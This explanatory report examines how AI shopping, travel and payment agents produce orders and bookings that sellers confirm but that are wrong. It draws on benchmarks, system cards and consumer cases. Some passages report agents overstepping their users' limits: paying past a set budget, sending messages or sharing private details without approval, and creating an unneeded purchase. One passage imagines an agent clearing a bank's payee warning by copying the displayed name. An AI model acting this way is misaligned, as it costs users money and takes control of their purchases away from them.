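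Suppose the user in the same invented example compares the contents of each confirmation with the instruction. Everything appears to match for 98% of the correct orders and for 10% of the wrong ones, where the email omits the relevant detail or the user overlooks it. An apparent match then has a likelihood ratio of 9.8, which raises the odds that an order is correct from 5.3 to 1 to about 52 to 1, a probability of about 98%. About 89% of the orders with an apparent mismatch are wrong.

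The remaining 11% are correct orders that look wrong, sometimes simply because of a product name. *Same Executions, Different Gaps* (2026) describes a task in which an agent had to buy a "Development Laptop (PC)" and the confirmation named a Dell XPS 13. One method of judging the run counted this as a wrong purchase, but the shop's product page showed that both names referred to the same item. A confirmation is useful only if the person or program checking it knows what its words refer to.

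### Sellers that receive the instruction

The second premise would be weaker if sellers received the instruction or a summary of it. Some payment protocols partly do this through mandates, signed digital records of what a user authorised an agent to buy. A seller's system could then refuse an order for size 8 if the mandate specified size 9, and a confirmation from that system would be evidence that the size was right.

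The protection would cover only the conditions in the record that the seller's system compared with the order. If the agent misunderstood the user before writing the record, the order and the record would agree, but both would be wrong. Conditions the user didn't state, such as buying only one pair, would be missing unless somebody added them.

### How common wrong but valid orders are

The figure of 150 wrong orders in 1,000 attempts was invented, and the real one is hard to estimate. The most useful measure would be the share of confirmed orders that fail a condition, which can differ greatly from the share of attempts that end in a wrong order. If half of all attempts produce no order and a tenth produce a wrong one, one in five confirmed orders is wrong.

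A trial of mistakes by a developer appears in OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document for a web agent that the company released in January 2025. OpenAI ran the model without its safeguards on 100 prompts resembling tasks it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. It found 13 errors that caused some nuisance, of which 8 could easily be undone within a few minutes. The other 5 were irreversible to some degree or possibly severe:

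- an email to the wrong recipient
- two cases in which the agent wrongly removed email labels in bulk
- a reminder to take medication with the wrong date
- a wrong item in a food delivery order

Only the last of these is literally a wrong order, but the email and the reminder show the same problem. A mail program will send a message to any working address, and a calendar will accept a reminder for any date. The card does not describe the 8 reversible errors, so some of them may also have been wrong purchases.

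OpenAI estimated that having the agent ask for the user's approval before acting reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. OpenAI calls these requests "confirmations", but they are different from a seller's confirmation message. On 607 test tasks, the agent asked for approval in an average of 92% of the cases where it should have. These requests can prevent wrong orders only if the user notices the mistake.

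In its later 2025 documents, OpenAI repeated the test of approval requests but did not give a new count of mistakes. When OpenAI (2025) moved Operator to its o3 model in May, the agent asked for approval in 94% of the relevant cases and before every financial transaction in the test. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published in July, lists buying the wrong product as a risk. It reports that the agent asked for approval before 91% of relevant actions, which OpenAI considers an underestimate, and before every financial transaction. These figures measure how often users had a chance to catch an error, but not how often errors occurred.

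A trial of 100 prompts leaves the error rate uncertain, even for the agent it tested. OpenAI chose the prompts before the public had used the product, so they were not a random sample of users' tasks. Even if they had been, 13 errors would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 21%. The card also does not give the number of prompts that involved a purchase, so readers cannot use it to calculate the rate of wrong orders per purchase. A trial of this size can also miss rare errors. If 1% of purchases went wrong, a test of 100 purchases would still have a 37% chance of finding no error.

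More recent figures come from Wajo, which sells a personal assistant called Fo. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) tested Fo, along with three models given only basic instructions, in a simulated world of shops, restaurants, airlines and other businesses. The graders checked each business's records to see whether the agent had made the booking, for the right person, and changed nothing else. GLM 5.3 Flash completed 50% of its errand runs, GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, Claude Opus 5.5 64% and Fo 71%.

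The remaining runs include agents that gave up, so not all of them were wrong orders. But the trial clearly shows how a wrong order can arise. In some errands, shipping charges pushed the total over the user's budget at checkout. With Fo's additional instructions, the agent stopped there, while with only basic instructions it paid and told the user afterwards. A shop would have had no reason to withhold a confirmation, because the user had set the budget for the agent, not for the shop.

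Olieslagers and colleagues also ran tasks designed to tempt agents into doing something the user had not approved, mostly sending messages or sharing private details. They found clear harms in 34 of 175 runs with GLM 5.3 Flash, 15 of 174 with Claude Opus 5.5, 27 of 169 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 172 with Fo. The result for Fo is encouraging, but the graders had flagged 10 violations by Fo, and the company's own team decided that none was a clear harm. Even if the runs were independent, zero in 172 would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 2%, and they were not fully independent because each task was run three times. Since the tasks were built to tempt the agents, the rates for all four do not carry over to ordinary errands.

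ClawBench comes closer to ordinary use because its 153 tasks take place on 144 live websites. To avoid placing real orders, Zhang and colleagues blocked the final request before it reached the company's server. Only 111 of 1,224 runs by eight models triggered this block. They then examined a sample of 26 failures by the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Four involved a wrong product variant. In 8 others, the site's bot defences stopped the agent, and in 7 the agent stopped before submitting. Most of these failures would have left the user without an order rather than with a wrong one.

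At most 3 of those 4 cases could have been wrong but valid orders. In the other, the instruction was to order a Big Mac and a 20-piece McNuggets through DoorDash. The agent chose "20 Chicken McNuggets (Serves 2)", and the judge objected that it was not two separate ten-piece portions. The agent's choice looks right given the wording of the instruction. Its final request also lacked the cart's identification number, so the attempt would not have produced an order anyway. Because the researchers blocked every final request, the sellers' own checks never ran, and the experiment cannot show how many wrong orders those sellers would have confirmed.

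*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that failure rates on live sites also mix the agent's mistakes with obstacles created by the site. Failure rates can also include scoring errors. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) had people review the GPT-5.5 runs that an automatic scorer had rejected. In the setting with the best results, 12 of the 114 rejected runs had succeeded. Common failures among the other 102 included endless scrolling, premature answers and incomplete forms, few of which would produce a confirmed order in a shop. Finding the error rate for confirmed purchases would require checking each purchase against what the user had asked for.

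## Wrong variant, quantity or price in shopping orders

A web agent can order the wrong variant of a product, such as the wrong size, colour or condition. It can also order the wrong quantity or pay the wrong price. Shops accept all three mistakes because another customer might want exactly that order, but some mistakes show up much more clearly in the confirmation than others.

### How often agents buy or change the wrong thing

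Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *A Functionality-Grounded Benchmark for Evaluating Web Agents in E-commerce Domains*, counted plain failures separately from mistakes that affect the user. Their benchmark, Amazon-Bench, has 400 tasks on the live Amazon.com site, such as buying blue Sony headphones or adding a delivery address. GPT-4.1 wrote the tasks from the buttons, boxes and forms on about 100 Amazon pages, and people then reviewed the tasks.

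A run is a benign failure if the agent does not complete the task but does the user no harm, such as when it fails to add an address. It is a harmful failure if the agent makes a change the user did not want, such as adding a wrong address, putting the wrong number of items in the cart, or completing the task with an unwanted side effect.

The researchers tested seven agents. Five were language models with the same basic browser controls, and the others were Amazon's Nova Act and WebVoyager, which ran on Claude 3.7. Between 4% and 9% of all runs ended in a harmful failure, depending on the agent. Many tasks, such as reading reviews, offered little opportunity for harm. The rates were much higher in the tasks that involved acting on a product, usually by buying it or putting it in the cart:

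| Agent | Successes | Harmful failures | Harmful failures as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Act | 53.2% | 13.0% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.6% | 15.6% | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 | 54.6% | 18.2% | 25% |
| o4-mini | 52.0% | 20.8% | 29% |
| WebVoyager | 48.1% | 19.5% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40.3% | 18.2% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 42.9% | 23.4% | 35% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, leaves out the runs that failed without harm. It roughly estimates how often a completed order would be wrong. The estimate may be too high for actual orders, because many of the mistakes were in the cart, where a user could still correct them before paying. Nova Act had the lowest rate of harmful failures, but it also completed fewer tasks than GPT-4.1, so the two have the same share in this column.

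These figures are uncertain. The percentages imply only 77 product tasks, so GPT-4.1's 15.6% is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 25%. GPT-4o judged the runs and agreed with human reviewers on 92.5% of a sample of 120. The models also date from 2024 and 2025.

A newer model made fewer cart errors in *ShopGym* (Savadikar, Zhao et al., 2026), a study by researchers at Shopify and North Carolina State University. GPT-5 carried out shopping tasks on three real online shops and on simulated copies of them. It completed 72.7% of the runs on the real shops. The final cart was wrong in 7.8% of the failures, or about 2% of all runs. The two studies are not directly comparable, since some of ShopGym's tasks only involved finding a product or a policy page. Many failures also came from skipping a required page, which would not necessarily lead to a wrong order.

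### Wrong variant

An agent may order a default size or colour because it did not change the selection. Choosing one option can also reset another. If an agent selects size 9 and then black, but the shop has no black shoes in size 9, the page may switch to an available size. An agent that adds a product directly from the search results may never see the size and colour menus.

An agent can also choose the wrong listing. Two products may have nearly the same name and photograph, as with the decoy kitchen product that Opus 4.7 bought in BreakingWeb. A single product page on a marketplace may also combine new and refurbished offers from several sellers, and an agent looking for the lowest price may pick a refurbished one if the user didn't specify "new".

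If the requested variant is out of stock, the agent may choose the closest alternative. Some grocery services also make substitutions themselves while packing an order, so the first email lists what the agent ordered, and only the final receipt lists what the customer is getting.

ShopGym suggests that agents find products more easily than they meet exact requirements. On the real shops, GPT-5 succeeded in every run that asked for a product by its exact title, but in only 66.7% of runs that required filtering a collection, for example by colour. Savadikar and colleagues report that in most failures the agent reached the right collection, product or cart but missed a requirement such as a filter, a variant or a particular page. They do not report how many of these failures involved a wrong variant.

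An agent may also choose a variant before the customer has decided on one. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde tested eight open-weight models in their simulated shop. In 1.8% of Gemma 4 31B's cart additions and 15.3% of GPT-OSS 20B's, the customer had not yet confirmed the variant and quantity. The agent was guessing in these cases, though a guess can turn out to be right.

Sometimes the agent picks a real product but describes it wrongly. In one conversation, GPT-OSS recommended liquorice twists as "slightly crunchy", although the shop's catalogue described them as chewy. The customer chose a different product. If they had wanted something crunchy and bought the twists on this advice, the confirmation would have matched the product they agreed to buy, even though it wasn't what they wanted.

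Confirmations for clothes and shoes usually give the size and colour, because the warehouse needs them to pick the right item. With other products, the variant may be hidden in a long title that the email cuts short, or in a model number that means little to the buyer. The seller's name and the word "refurbished" may appear only in small print or in the full order record. An unfamiliar seller name does not prove a mistake, as the laptop order showed.

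### Wrong quantity

Agents can order too many of an item by adding it to the cart twice. One Amazon-Bench task was to put a single Coach shoulder bag in the cart. The agent running on Claude 3.7 completed the task by clicking "Add to cart" in the search results. But it failed to detect that the bag had been added, so it opened the product page and clicked the button again, leaving two bags in the cart.

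Retrying the last step of a purchase can create a second order rather than double the quantity in the first. Suppose an agent submits an order for one bag, the connection drops before the success page loads, and the agent submits the order again. Some shops recognise the repeated request and ignore it, but others create a second order with its own number. Each confirmation then correctly shows one bag, so the user will see the mistake only if they notice both.

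Selling items in packs can also lead to the wrong quantity. If a user asks for 12 bottles of water and the agent sets the quantity to 12 on a page that sells packs of six, the shop will send 72 bottles. The confirmation shows "Quantity: 12", the number the user asked for. The product name may include the pack size, and the price per line is another clue.

Many shops also keep a cart between visits, so an agent that adds a product and goes straight to checkout may also buy something the user left there weeks ago. The confirmation lists the extra product on its own line, but a user who is looking only for the item they asked for may stop reading once they find it.

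Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde use two measures to distinguish missing items from extra ones:

recall = wanted units in the cart ÷ all the units the customer wanted

precision = wanted units in the cart ÷ all the units in the cart

Extra units of a wanted product count as unwanted. If a customer wants one bag and the cart contains two, recall is 1 because nothing is missing, but precision is 0.5 because one of the two bags is extra.

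In one run, a customer began by asking Qwen3.5-35B for "some shirts n sneakers" and then chose particular products. The final cart had a recall of 1.0 but a precision of 0.344, so about 66% of the units in it were unwanted. It contained all 15 products the customer wanted, along with 13 others, and it had nine units of one product where the customer wanted one.

A user who checked the 15 products against a receipt for that cart would find them all and might conclude that the order was right. The user would also have to check that they had asked for every line on the receipt.

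Few carts were this bad, but surplus items were fairly common. The eight models ran 100 shopping conversations each, and about 453 of the 800 ended with everything the customer wanted in the cart. About 73 of those carts (16%) also contained surplus items or units. Missing items were the bigger problem overall. Average recall ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 across the models, and average precision from 0.87 to 0.97. The study scored carts rather than placed orders, and its agents used software tools instead of web pages, so they could not misread a menu or accidentally click a button twice.

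Items can also go missing in web forms. In a run reported in the purchasing study *Anchor* (May 2026), GPT-5.5 worked as a supplier's clerk, using a browser to enter customers' orders in Odoo, a widely used business program. When it selected a product for the customer Flint Arena, the form showed a blank line, and the model noted that the selection did not seem to have worked. It continued without reopening the order to check that Odoo had saved a line for 17 units.

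A program then compared Odoo's records with the task and found that the orders did not cover everything the customers needed. The order-confirmation check also failed, so at least one required order was still unconfirmed. In Odoo, confirming an order turns a draft quotation into a firm sale, so checking the order's status would have revealed this. In a shop, a missing product would be harder to notice if the rest of the basket went through, because the shop would confirm the smaller order as usual.

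Such mistakes were much more common when agents worked through a browser. In *Anchor*, 66% of failed browser runs had at least one problem with creating, confirming, pricing or filling a customer's order, compared with 13% of failed runs in which agents wrote code that worked with Odoo directly. The forms may not account for the whole difference, since the coding agents also had other tools, but the blank line shows how a form can cause this kind of failure.

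An agent can also buy something it doesn't need. In another *Anchor* run, GPT-5.5 operated Odoo from screenshots and worked out that the stock in the warehouse covered the only order it should accept. It still created a purchase of 19 more units, noting that this was "not strictly necessary, but being explicit is important".

### Wrong price

A shop's server normally calculates the price, so an agent cannot type in a wrong one. It is more likely to accept a worse deal than was available, or a charge the user did not ask for. The shop accepts the order because it is selling at its advertised price.

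A product page may offer both a one-time purchase and a monthly subscription. The subscription is sometimes the default and often has the lower first price, so an agent told to find the cheapest option may choose it deliberately. The confirmation then shows a lower price than expected, and the only sign of the mistake may be a line about the next delivery.

A button's label doesn't always show what the button does. In one Amazon-Bench task, the agent had to set up a gift card so that Amazon would add $50 whenever the balance fell below $20. The button that starts these recurring charges is labeled "Buy Now". Nova Act chose the right settings but kept scrolling to look for a save button, so it failed without doing any harm. On a similar page, an agent meant to buy something once could start recurring charges if it left the recurring option selected and clicked "Buy Now".

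Preselected extras work in the same way. A checkout page may include insurance, a donation or faster delivery unless the buyer removes it. Most of the agents in Amazon-Bench received each page as a text outline that showed whether a box or button was selected. Nova Act and WebVoyager saw only the part of the page that fitted in the browser window, so they would have had to scroll to see a box further down. The confirmation will show the extra if the shop lists it on its own line, but the shop may instead include it in the delivery charge.

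A missed discount is harder to notice. Some shops give a discount only to buyers who tick a box next to the price or enter a code at checkout. If the agent does neither, the confirmation shows the full price, which is correct for the order as placed, usually without listing the coupon the agent could have used.

The same is true of discounts for buying in bulk. In one *Anchor* task, a supplier of sound panels charged $278.72 each, with a minimum order of 11. The only other supplier that could deliver in time charged $380.63, with a minimum of three. The reference solution was to buy 11 panels from the cheaper supplier in a single order, for $3,065.92. Splitting the purchase into orders of four and seven would have ruled out the cheaper supplier and cost about $1,121 more, even though both order confirmations would have been accurate.

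*Anchor* also checks whether the price on each purchase order matches the supplier's price for that quantity. GPT-5.5 failed this price-tier check in the run with the blank line and again in the run with the 19 unnecessary units, where it had noticed that the form showed $800.54 instead of the supplier's listed price of $865.41. Odoo lets the buyer edit the price field, so a purchase order can show a price that the supplier never offered. This would rarely happen on a retail receipt.

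Delivery fees can push an order over budget, as in the Fo trial, even if the agent chose the right product at the right price. Many shops calculate the fee only after they have the address, when the agent has almost finished. Agents may also find it hard to look up the fee in advance. In ShopGym, GPT-5 completed only 11.1% of the runs that involved finding a real shop's shipping policy. With three shops and three repetitions, this may be one success in nine, and a run could fail even if the agent found the right information, because it took the wrong route.

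The frequency of most of these pricing mistakes is unknown. Amazon-Bench does not give separate rates for unwanted subscriptions, preselected extras or missed discounts. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde's simulated shop had a tool for applying coupons, but none of the study's 44 metrics measures whether the agent obtained a discount. The study's agents also faced no delivery charges.

### What a careful reader could see on a receipt

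A wrong quantity is usually the easiest of the three errors to spot on the shop's itemised receipt, because the receipt lists the quantity of each product and the user knows how many they wanted. The main exceptions are packs that look like single units and a duplicate order that has its own receipt.

A user can spot a wrong variant if the receipt lists the feature that matters to them. A careful reader would notice "size 8" or "navy", but could easily miss a refurbished product or last year's model if the receipt gives only a short product name. They would need to open the product page or the full order record to check.

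Price errors are the hardest to see, although a user who compares the total with the budget and questions unfamiliar charges should notice expensive delivery or added insurance. A missed coupon or bulk discount normally doesn't appear on the receipt, and a subscription may look like a cheap single purchase until the second parcel arrives. To find these errors, the user would have to compare the price with the shop's current offers and check their account for active subscriptions. A payment receipt from the bank would show only a double charge or a total that was too high.

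## Wrong date, passenger or recipient in bookings and payments

A ticket for the wrong day or a transfer to the wrong account is harder to put right than an order for the wrong shoes, which the shopper can usually send back. The confirmation often shows the mistake, but the wrong details can look normal. For example, if an agent books a flight to a wedding for Friday 19 June instead of Friday 12 June, either date would look normal in the airline's email, and only the traveller knows which one is right.

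The timing of the harm also differs. A traveller may not notice a wrong date until check-in, months after booking, while a bank transfer can reach a stranger within seconds. Legal protection is also weaker, since EU consumers can withdraw from most online purchases of goods within 14 days, but not from purchases of plane tickets or hotel rooms for particular dates.

### Dates

A web agent has to turn the user's words into a calendar date and then enter that date on the site, and it can make a mistake at either step. A British user who writes 4/7 means 4 July, but an agent may read it as 7 April. If the day is 13 or higher, the form would reject the swapped date because there is no 13th month. Of the 144 dates in a year with a day of 12 or lower, 12 stay the same when swapped, such as 5 May. The other 132, or 36% of the year, become a different date, which a site will accept unless it has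 already passed.

No form can detect a misunderstanding about "next Friday". Some people who say it on a Wednesday mean the Friday two days away, and others mean the one nine days away. "Three days from Monday" can mean two nights in a hotel or three. An agent can also book the wrong night when a flight lands after midnight. A passenger who lands at 00:40 on 6 June needs a room for the night of 5 June, but an agent that copies the arrival date into the hotel's form will book a room that the guest can't enter until that afternoon.

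A confirmation that gives the weekday makes some date errors easier to spot. A date that is one day off falls on a different weekday, and so does the same day of a neighbouring month, except between February and March outside a leap year. A mistake of exactly one week leaves the weekday unchanged. In Mint's *Sometimes It’s Not the Airline’s Fault. It’s Yours*, a reporter describes making this mistake while hurriedly booking a flight from Paris to Portugal on a phone. The reporter discovered it at the airport, lost the $150 ticket and paid $400 for a seat on another airline.

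An agent that has understood the date can still select the wrong one in a calendar. It often has to click an arrow until the right month appears and then click the day. Most day numbers appear in every month, so an agent that forgets the arrow selects a real date in the wrong month. *MobiFlow* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phone apps, instructs the agent to check the month on display before choosing a day and not to "just click an identical date number". *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) points out that a booking task gets harder as the date moves further into the future, because the agent may have to click through more months. A mistake in a trip booked far ahead can also go unnoticed for longer.

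Some calendars change a date the agent has already set. If the agent moves the outbound flight to a day after the return, the site may clear the return date or move it later. If the agent checked the return date before this change, that check is out of date.

*UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark by researchers at the automation company UiPath, includes 20 date-picking tasks with variations such as date ranges, time zones and rules that make some dates unavailable. Five models completed 67% to 85% of the benchmark's 136 simple tasks, while people completed 97.9%. The simple tasks also include forms, menus and tables, so these figures don't measure date errors alone, but they suggest that agents still had more trouble than people with ordinary page controls.

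Wrong dates in bookings long predate web agents. The consumer advocate Elliott, in *Surprise! She booked the wrong date for her husband’s flight*, describes how Patricia Alexander used a travel agency to buy flights from Minneapolis to Las Vegas for her husband and son. Five days after booking, she saw the wrong return date on Delta's website. By her account, the agency blamed a glitch, and the site showed the right date later that day. When her husband and son tried to check in for the flight home, Delta told them their return flight was two days away. They paid $996 for new tickets and waited 12 hours.

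According to Alexander's emails to the agency, however, she had chosen the wrong date herself, and the agency had cancelled the reservation and rebooked it. The agency did not answer Elliott's team, so it is unclear who made the final error. In both accounts, a valid booking for the wrong day caused no trouble until somebody compared it with the travellers' plans.

### Wrong fields in tests of travel agents

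Tests on travel sites suggest that agents get the place right more often than the dates or the number of guests. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-Grained Evaluation* (Logeswaran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces BookingArena, a set of 120 tasks on 20 live sites such as Booking.com, Airbnb and Google Flights. The agents had to search and make selections but not pay. The researchers split each task into conditions, such as the city, the start date and the end date, and GPT-4o judged each one from the last screenshot and the page's web address. A run succeeded only if it met every condition.

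OpenAI's Operator, the best of the five agents, met 68.7% of the conditions on average but succeeded in only 33.0% of the tasks. Logeswaran and colleagues attribute the gap to dates that were one day off, such as 14 May instead of 15 May. On Google Flights, Operator met 88.1% of the conditions but succeeded in 40% of the tasks. A user who glanced at such a result would find most of it right.

The researchers also trained an agent of their own on a fairly small model and reported how often it met the most common conditions:

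| Condition | Share of tasks in which the agent met it |
|---|---|
| Location | 79% |
| Departure location | 73% |
| Destination | 67% |
| Return date | 64% |
| Departure date | 56% |
| Start date | 55% |
| End date | 47% |
| Number of guests | 25% |

An agent that got stuck early, or that the site blocked, also failed the later conditions, so these figures do not mean that the agent would have booked the wrong number of guests three times out of four. But the number of guests is easy to get wrong without noticing, because many sites fill it in with a default. The agents tested are also old by late-2026 standards, since the version of Operator dates from March 2025.

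The study found that the judge became too lenient when it could see the agent's log as well as the page, a problem that also affects anyone who checks a booking by reading the log. If the log recorded that the agent had typed "New York", the judge often treated the field as containing New York, whether or not the entry had worked. Its rulings also agreed less with those of human reviewers. The page's URL was more useful evidence because travel sites often include the city and dates in it.

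Newer models have also struggled on live travel sites, but largely because they did not finish the tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' ClawBench experiment, the eight models completed between 0% and 30.8% of the travel tasks, and the percentages imply only 13 such tasks. Across all kinds of task, six of the eight models often reached the final confirmation step but did not submit the request.

In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) tested six agents on 1,800 tasks across ten imitation websites, including shops, a housing site and an email service. After finding the right item, the agents failed to act on it correctly between 6% and 26% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest failure rate, and GPT-5.4 failed about 8% of the time. In one example, an agent opened the right colleague's message but reacted with the wrong emoji. A similar error in travel would be choosing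 the right hotel but entering the wrong nights. Some of the failures may be runs in which the agent never took the last step, so the share that would leave a wrong booking is probably lower.

In November 2026, shortly after United announced its block on booking agents, a reporter for the travel magazine Afar tried two of them. The reporter asked Google's Gemini agent for a nonstop flight from any Washington-area airport to Cancún, with specific dates and baggage rules. The agent took 21 minutes to find a $767 JetBlue flight, then filled in the passenger's details from the chat and asked for approval before buying. Meta's Muse took three minutes to find a fare $138 lower, and asked whether the reporter was ready to book before requesting passport and contact details.

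The reporter does not describe completing a purchase with either agent, so the trial does not show how often they would issue a wrong ticket. It does show that an agent may have to copy the passenger's name from a chat message into the form. Afar cites a Skift survey in which 2% of leisure travellers were willing to let an autonomous agent book a ticket.

### Cities and airports with similar names

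A passenger may not notice a wrong destination on a ticket when its name differs from the right one by a single letter. Edward Gamson, an American dentist, wanted to fly with his partner from Washington through London to Granada in Spain, but the last flight on the booking went to Grenada, a Caribbean island. In his lawsuit, Gamson said he had explained his plans to the British Airways agent who made the reservation, according to South China Morning Post's *Couple sues British Airways over Grenada-Granada holiday mix-up*. The Independent's *The flight where check-in turned into cock-up* reports that the couple became concerned only when the in-flight map showed the plane heading west. They landed some nine hours later, 4,000 miles from Granada.

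According to the couple's complaint, their electronic tickets gave the destination only as "Grenada", with no country, airport code or flight duration. The tickets correctly described the flight British Airways had sold them, and the only sign of the mistake was the letter "e". Any of the missing details would have made it much more obvious, since the airport codes are GRX for Granada and GND for Grenada, and a flight from London to southern Spain takes about three hours.

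The couple also planned to fly back to America from Lisbon, which makes sense after a visit to Spain but not after one to the Caribbean. A person or program that looked at the whole trip could have noticed the mismatch even without knowing how to spell Granada.

British Airways refused to refund the couple's £2,650 first-class tickets, and they sought $34,000 in damages. A week before their trip, another passenger bound for Granada had ended up in Grenada, and Avios, the airline's sister company, had reimbursed her. In June 2014, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia sent the couple's case back to the local court where they had filed it (*Gamson v. British Airways, PLC*, 2014). Courthouse News reports that the airline had relied on the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. The judge noted that the treaty deals with damages from "the carriage of passengers"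 and not from their booking. He decided only which court should hear the claim and did not rule on who was to blame for the wrong destination.

Language models can also confuse places. In a conversation from *T1-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents in fields such as travel, a user asked OpenAI's small GPT-5.4-nano for a flight from Washington to Colorado Springs. The agent took "Washington" to mean the state and kept trying cities there, such as Spokane and Tacoma, even after the user objected. This used up 21 of its 25 turns. It finally searched for "Washington" and booked a flight, but never got to the rest of the task, which was a hotel, an attraction and a rental car. A judge still gave the conversation 4.67 out of 5.

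This user avoided a worse outcome because the search returned no results. If the flight database had listed a flight from Spokane, the agent might have booked it, and the airline would have confirmed it as usual. Real travel sites list flights from most cities, so an agent that misreads a place name there is more likely to find a trip it can book.

Mint reports that travellers heading for Sydney, Australia, have bought tickets to Sydney, Nova Scotia. It also describes a woman who landed at Orlando Sanford airport, where her car rental company did not operate, and found that her car was waiting at Orlando International, 30 miles away. Her mistake would be harder to catch than the Granada one because both bookings were for Orlando. She would have had to compare the full airport names to find it.

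### Passenger names and existing reservations

An airline cannot tell that the user's mother was supposed to travel if the booking form contains the user's own name. An agent is likely to make this mistake because a travel site may offer the account holder's saved profile first. Nicknames are another risk, since a user who says "book a flight for Liz" may not mention that the name on Liz's passport is Elizabeth.

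People make the same mistake. In The Points Guy's *Using the wrong name cost me $500*, a reader named Kelly describes buying her daughter a $540 ticket to Iceland through the agency Vayama. She entered her daughter's middle initial and date of birth but her own first name, and noticed only months later. Icelandair refused to fix the ticket because it considered this a name change rather than a correction. Cancelling would cost $300 in fees and leave her $240 towards a new ticket, which by then cost $721. Kelly wondered whether her browser had filled in the name, but The Points Guy thought this unlikely because the other details were right.

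Icelandair's distinction is common among airlines. According to The Points Guy, correcting one wrong or missing letter may be free, while fixing swapped names or a bad misspelling will probably cost something. Putting a different person on the ticket usually means paying a change fee or cancelling and booking again. An agent that enters the account holder's name instead of the passenger's has therefore made one of the most expensive name errors, even though it looks less like a mistake than a typo does.

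Small differences can also matter, although staff may overlook them. The Los Angeles Times' *Correcting airline ticket errors a tricky business* describes a man named Stephen whose employer booked his ticket under "Steven". The US airport security agency said it could accept a discrepancy of one or two letters, but neither the airlines nor the booking site would correct the ticket. The company cancelled it and booked him on another airline. In India, according to Hindustan Times' *Noida startup founder questions AI support after boarding pass error*, security staff stopped a passenger because the last letter of her name was wrong on her boarding pass. Airline staff corrected it at the counter after 30 to 40 minutes.

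An agent that changes an existing trip can also open the wrong reservation. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a simulated customer who wanted to change an economy trip from Las Vegas to Houston. The airline's agent found his business-class trip between the same cities and discussed it for 16 turns before the customer corrected the mistake. A confirmation for either trip would have shown the right passenger and cities, so he would have needed the booking reference, cabin or date to tell them apart.

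The agent eventually updated the right reservation but charged a different payment method from the one the customer had confirmed. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, also found agents using the wrong credit card for flight bookings. They excluded one of their two airline set-ups from their results because test data had leaked into it, so their example is better evidence that this mistake happens than of how often it happens.

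### Wrong recipients and account numbers

If an agent leaves a shop's default address unchanged, a gift for the user's sister will go to the user's own home. The user may not notice the mistake in the confirmation because the address looks familiar. A wrong contact can be similarly hard to notice. If a user knows two people called Anna and asks an agent to pay "Anna" £200, the confirmation "You sent £200 to Anna" would be accurate whichever Anna received the money.

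The account number determines where a bank transfer goes. Article 88 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive treats a transfer as correctly executed with regard to the payee if the bank followed the "unique identifier", which for euro transfers is the IBAN (international bank account number). This applies even if the payer also gave a name that doesn't match the account. A bank's confirmation that it executed a payment can therefore be legally correct even if the money went to the wrong recipient.

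If the payer supplied the wrong identifier, the bank is not liable under the directive for the failed or misdirected payment. The payer's bank must still make reasonable efforts to recover the money, and the recipient's bank must cooperate. The payer's bank may charge for this if its contract with the payer allows it. If the attempt fails, the payer can ask the bank in writing for any information it has that would help in a legal claim against the recipient. Britain has kept similar rules in its own law.

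An IBAN is partly protected against typing errors. Two of its digits are chosen so that the IBAN, once the bank has rearranged it and turned its letters into digits, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. This test catches every error in a single digit, and only about one in 97 randomly wrong numbers passes it. It can't detect when an agent copies a complete IBAN from the wrong invoice or chooses the wrong saved contact, because that IBAN belongs to a real account.

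### Checking the payee's name

Banks in Britain and the EU have tried to reduce misdirected transfers by checking the payee's name as well as the account number. Britain's largest banks introduced this check, Confirmation of Payee, in 2020, and the payments regulator required about 400 more firms to offer it by the end of October 2024. Banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar check, verification of payee, since 9 October 2025. Payment firms in EU countries that do not use the euro have until July 2027. The EU check is free for the payer and covers ordinary and instant transfers in euros.

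The payer enters a name and an account number, and before the payer approves the transfer, their bank checks with the recipient's bank whether the two match. If the name nearly matches, the payer's bank shows the account holder's actual name. If it does not match, the bank warns that the money may go to the wrong account. The payer can still approve the transfer in either case.

To illustrate how much such a check could help, suppose that 10 of 1,000 transfers would go to the wrong account, and that the names match for 95% of the right transfers and 5% of the wrong ones. A match then raises the odds of the right account 19-fold, from 99:1 to 1,881:1. However, about 59 transfers would produce a warning, and about 50 of those would be correct payments with a nickname or a trading name in the form. A person or agent that sees mostly false alarms may learn to click past them.

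The bank's name check compares the name entered with the name on the account, so it can't detect that the agent chose the wrong person. If an agent picks the wrong Anna from a list of contacts, her name and account number will still match. If the bank reports a near match and shows the account holder's real name, an agent trying to be helpful might also copy that name into the form and try again. This would clear the warning without anyone confirming that the account belongs to the person the user meant to pay.

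The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking* describes a recent demonstration of a comparable check for air travel. A customer approved a particular flight and price, and Mastercard's system linked that approval to the payment made by Booked AI's agent. If the details had differed, the payment would not have gone ahead. This could stop an agent from switching the flight after the customer approved it, but it would not help a customer who had approved the wrong date without noticing.

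### How long there is to correct a booking

The period for correcting a flight booking cheaply usually starts at the time of booking, even if nobody notices the mistake until later. In the United States, a federal rule requires airlines either to hold a reservation at the quoted fare for 24 hours without payment or to let the customer cancel within 24 hours without a penalty. Elliott explains that the rule applies only to reservations made at least seven days before departure. It binds airlines rather than travel agencies, so a customer who booked through a travel site has to check whether the site offers the same terms.

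The Los Angeles Times warns that a passenger who cancels within the 24-hour cancellation period and rebooks may have to pay a higher fare. This is still usually much cheaper than finding the mistake later. Alexander noticed the wrong date five days after booking and Kelly noticed the wrong name after months, so both had missed the period.

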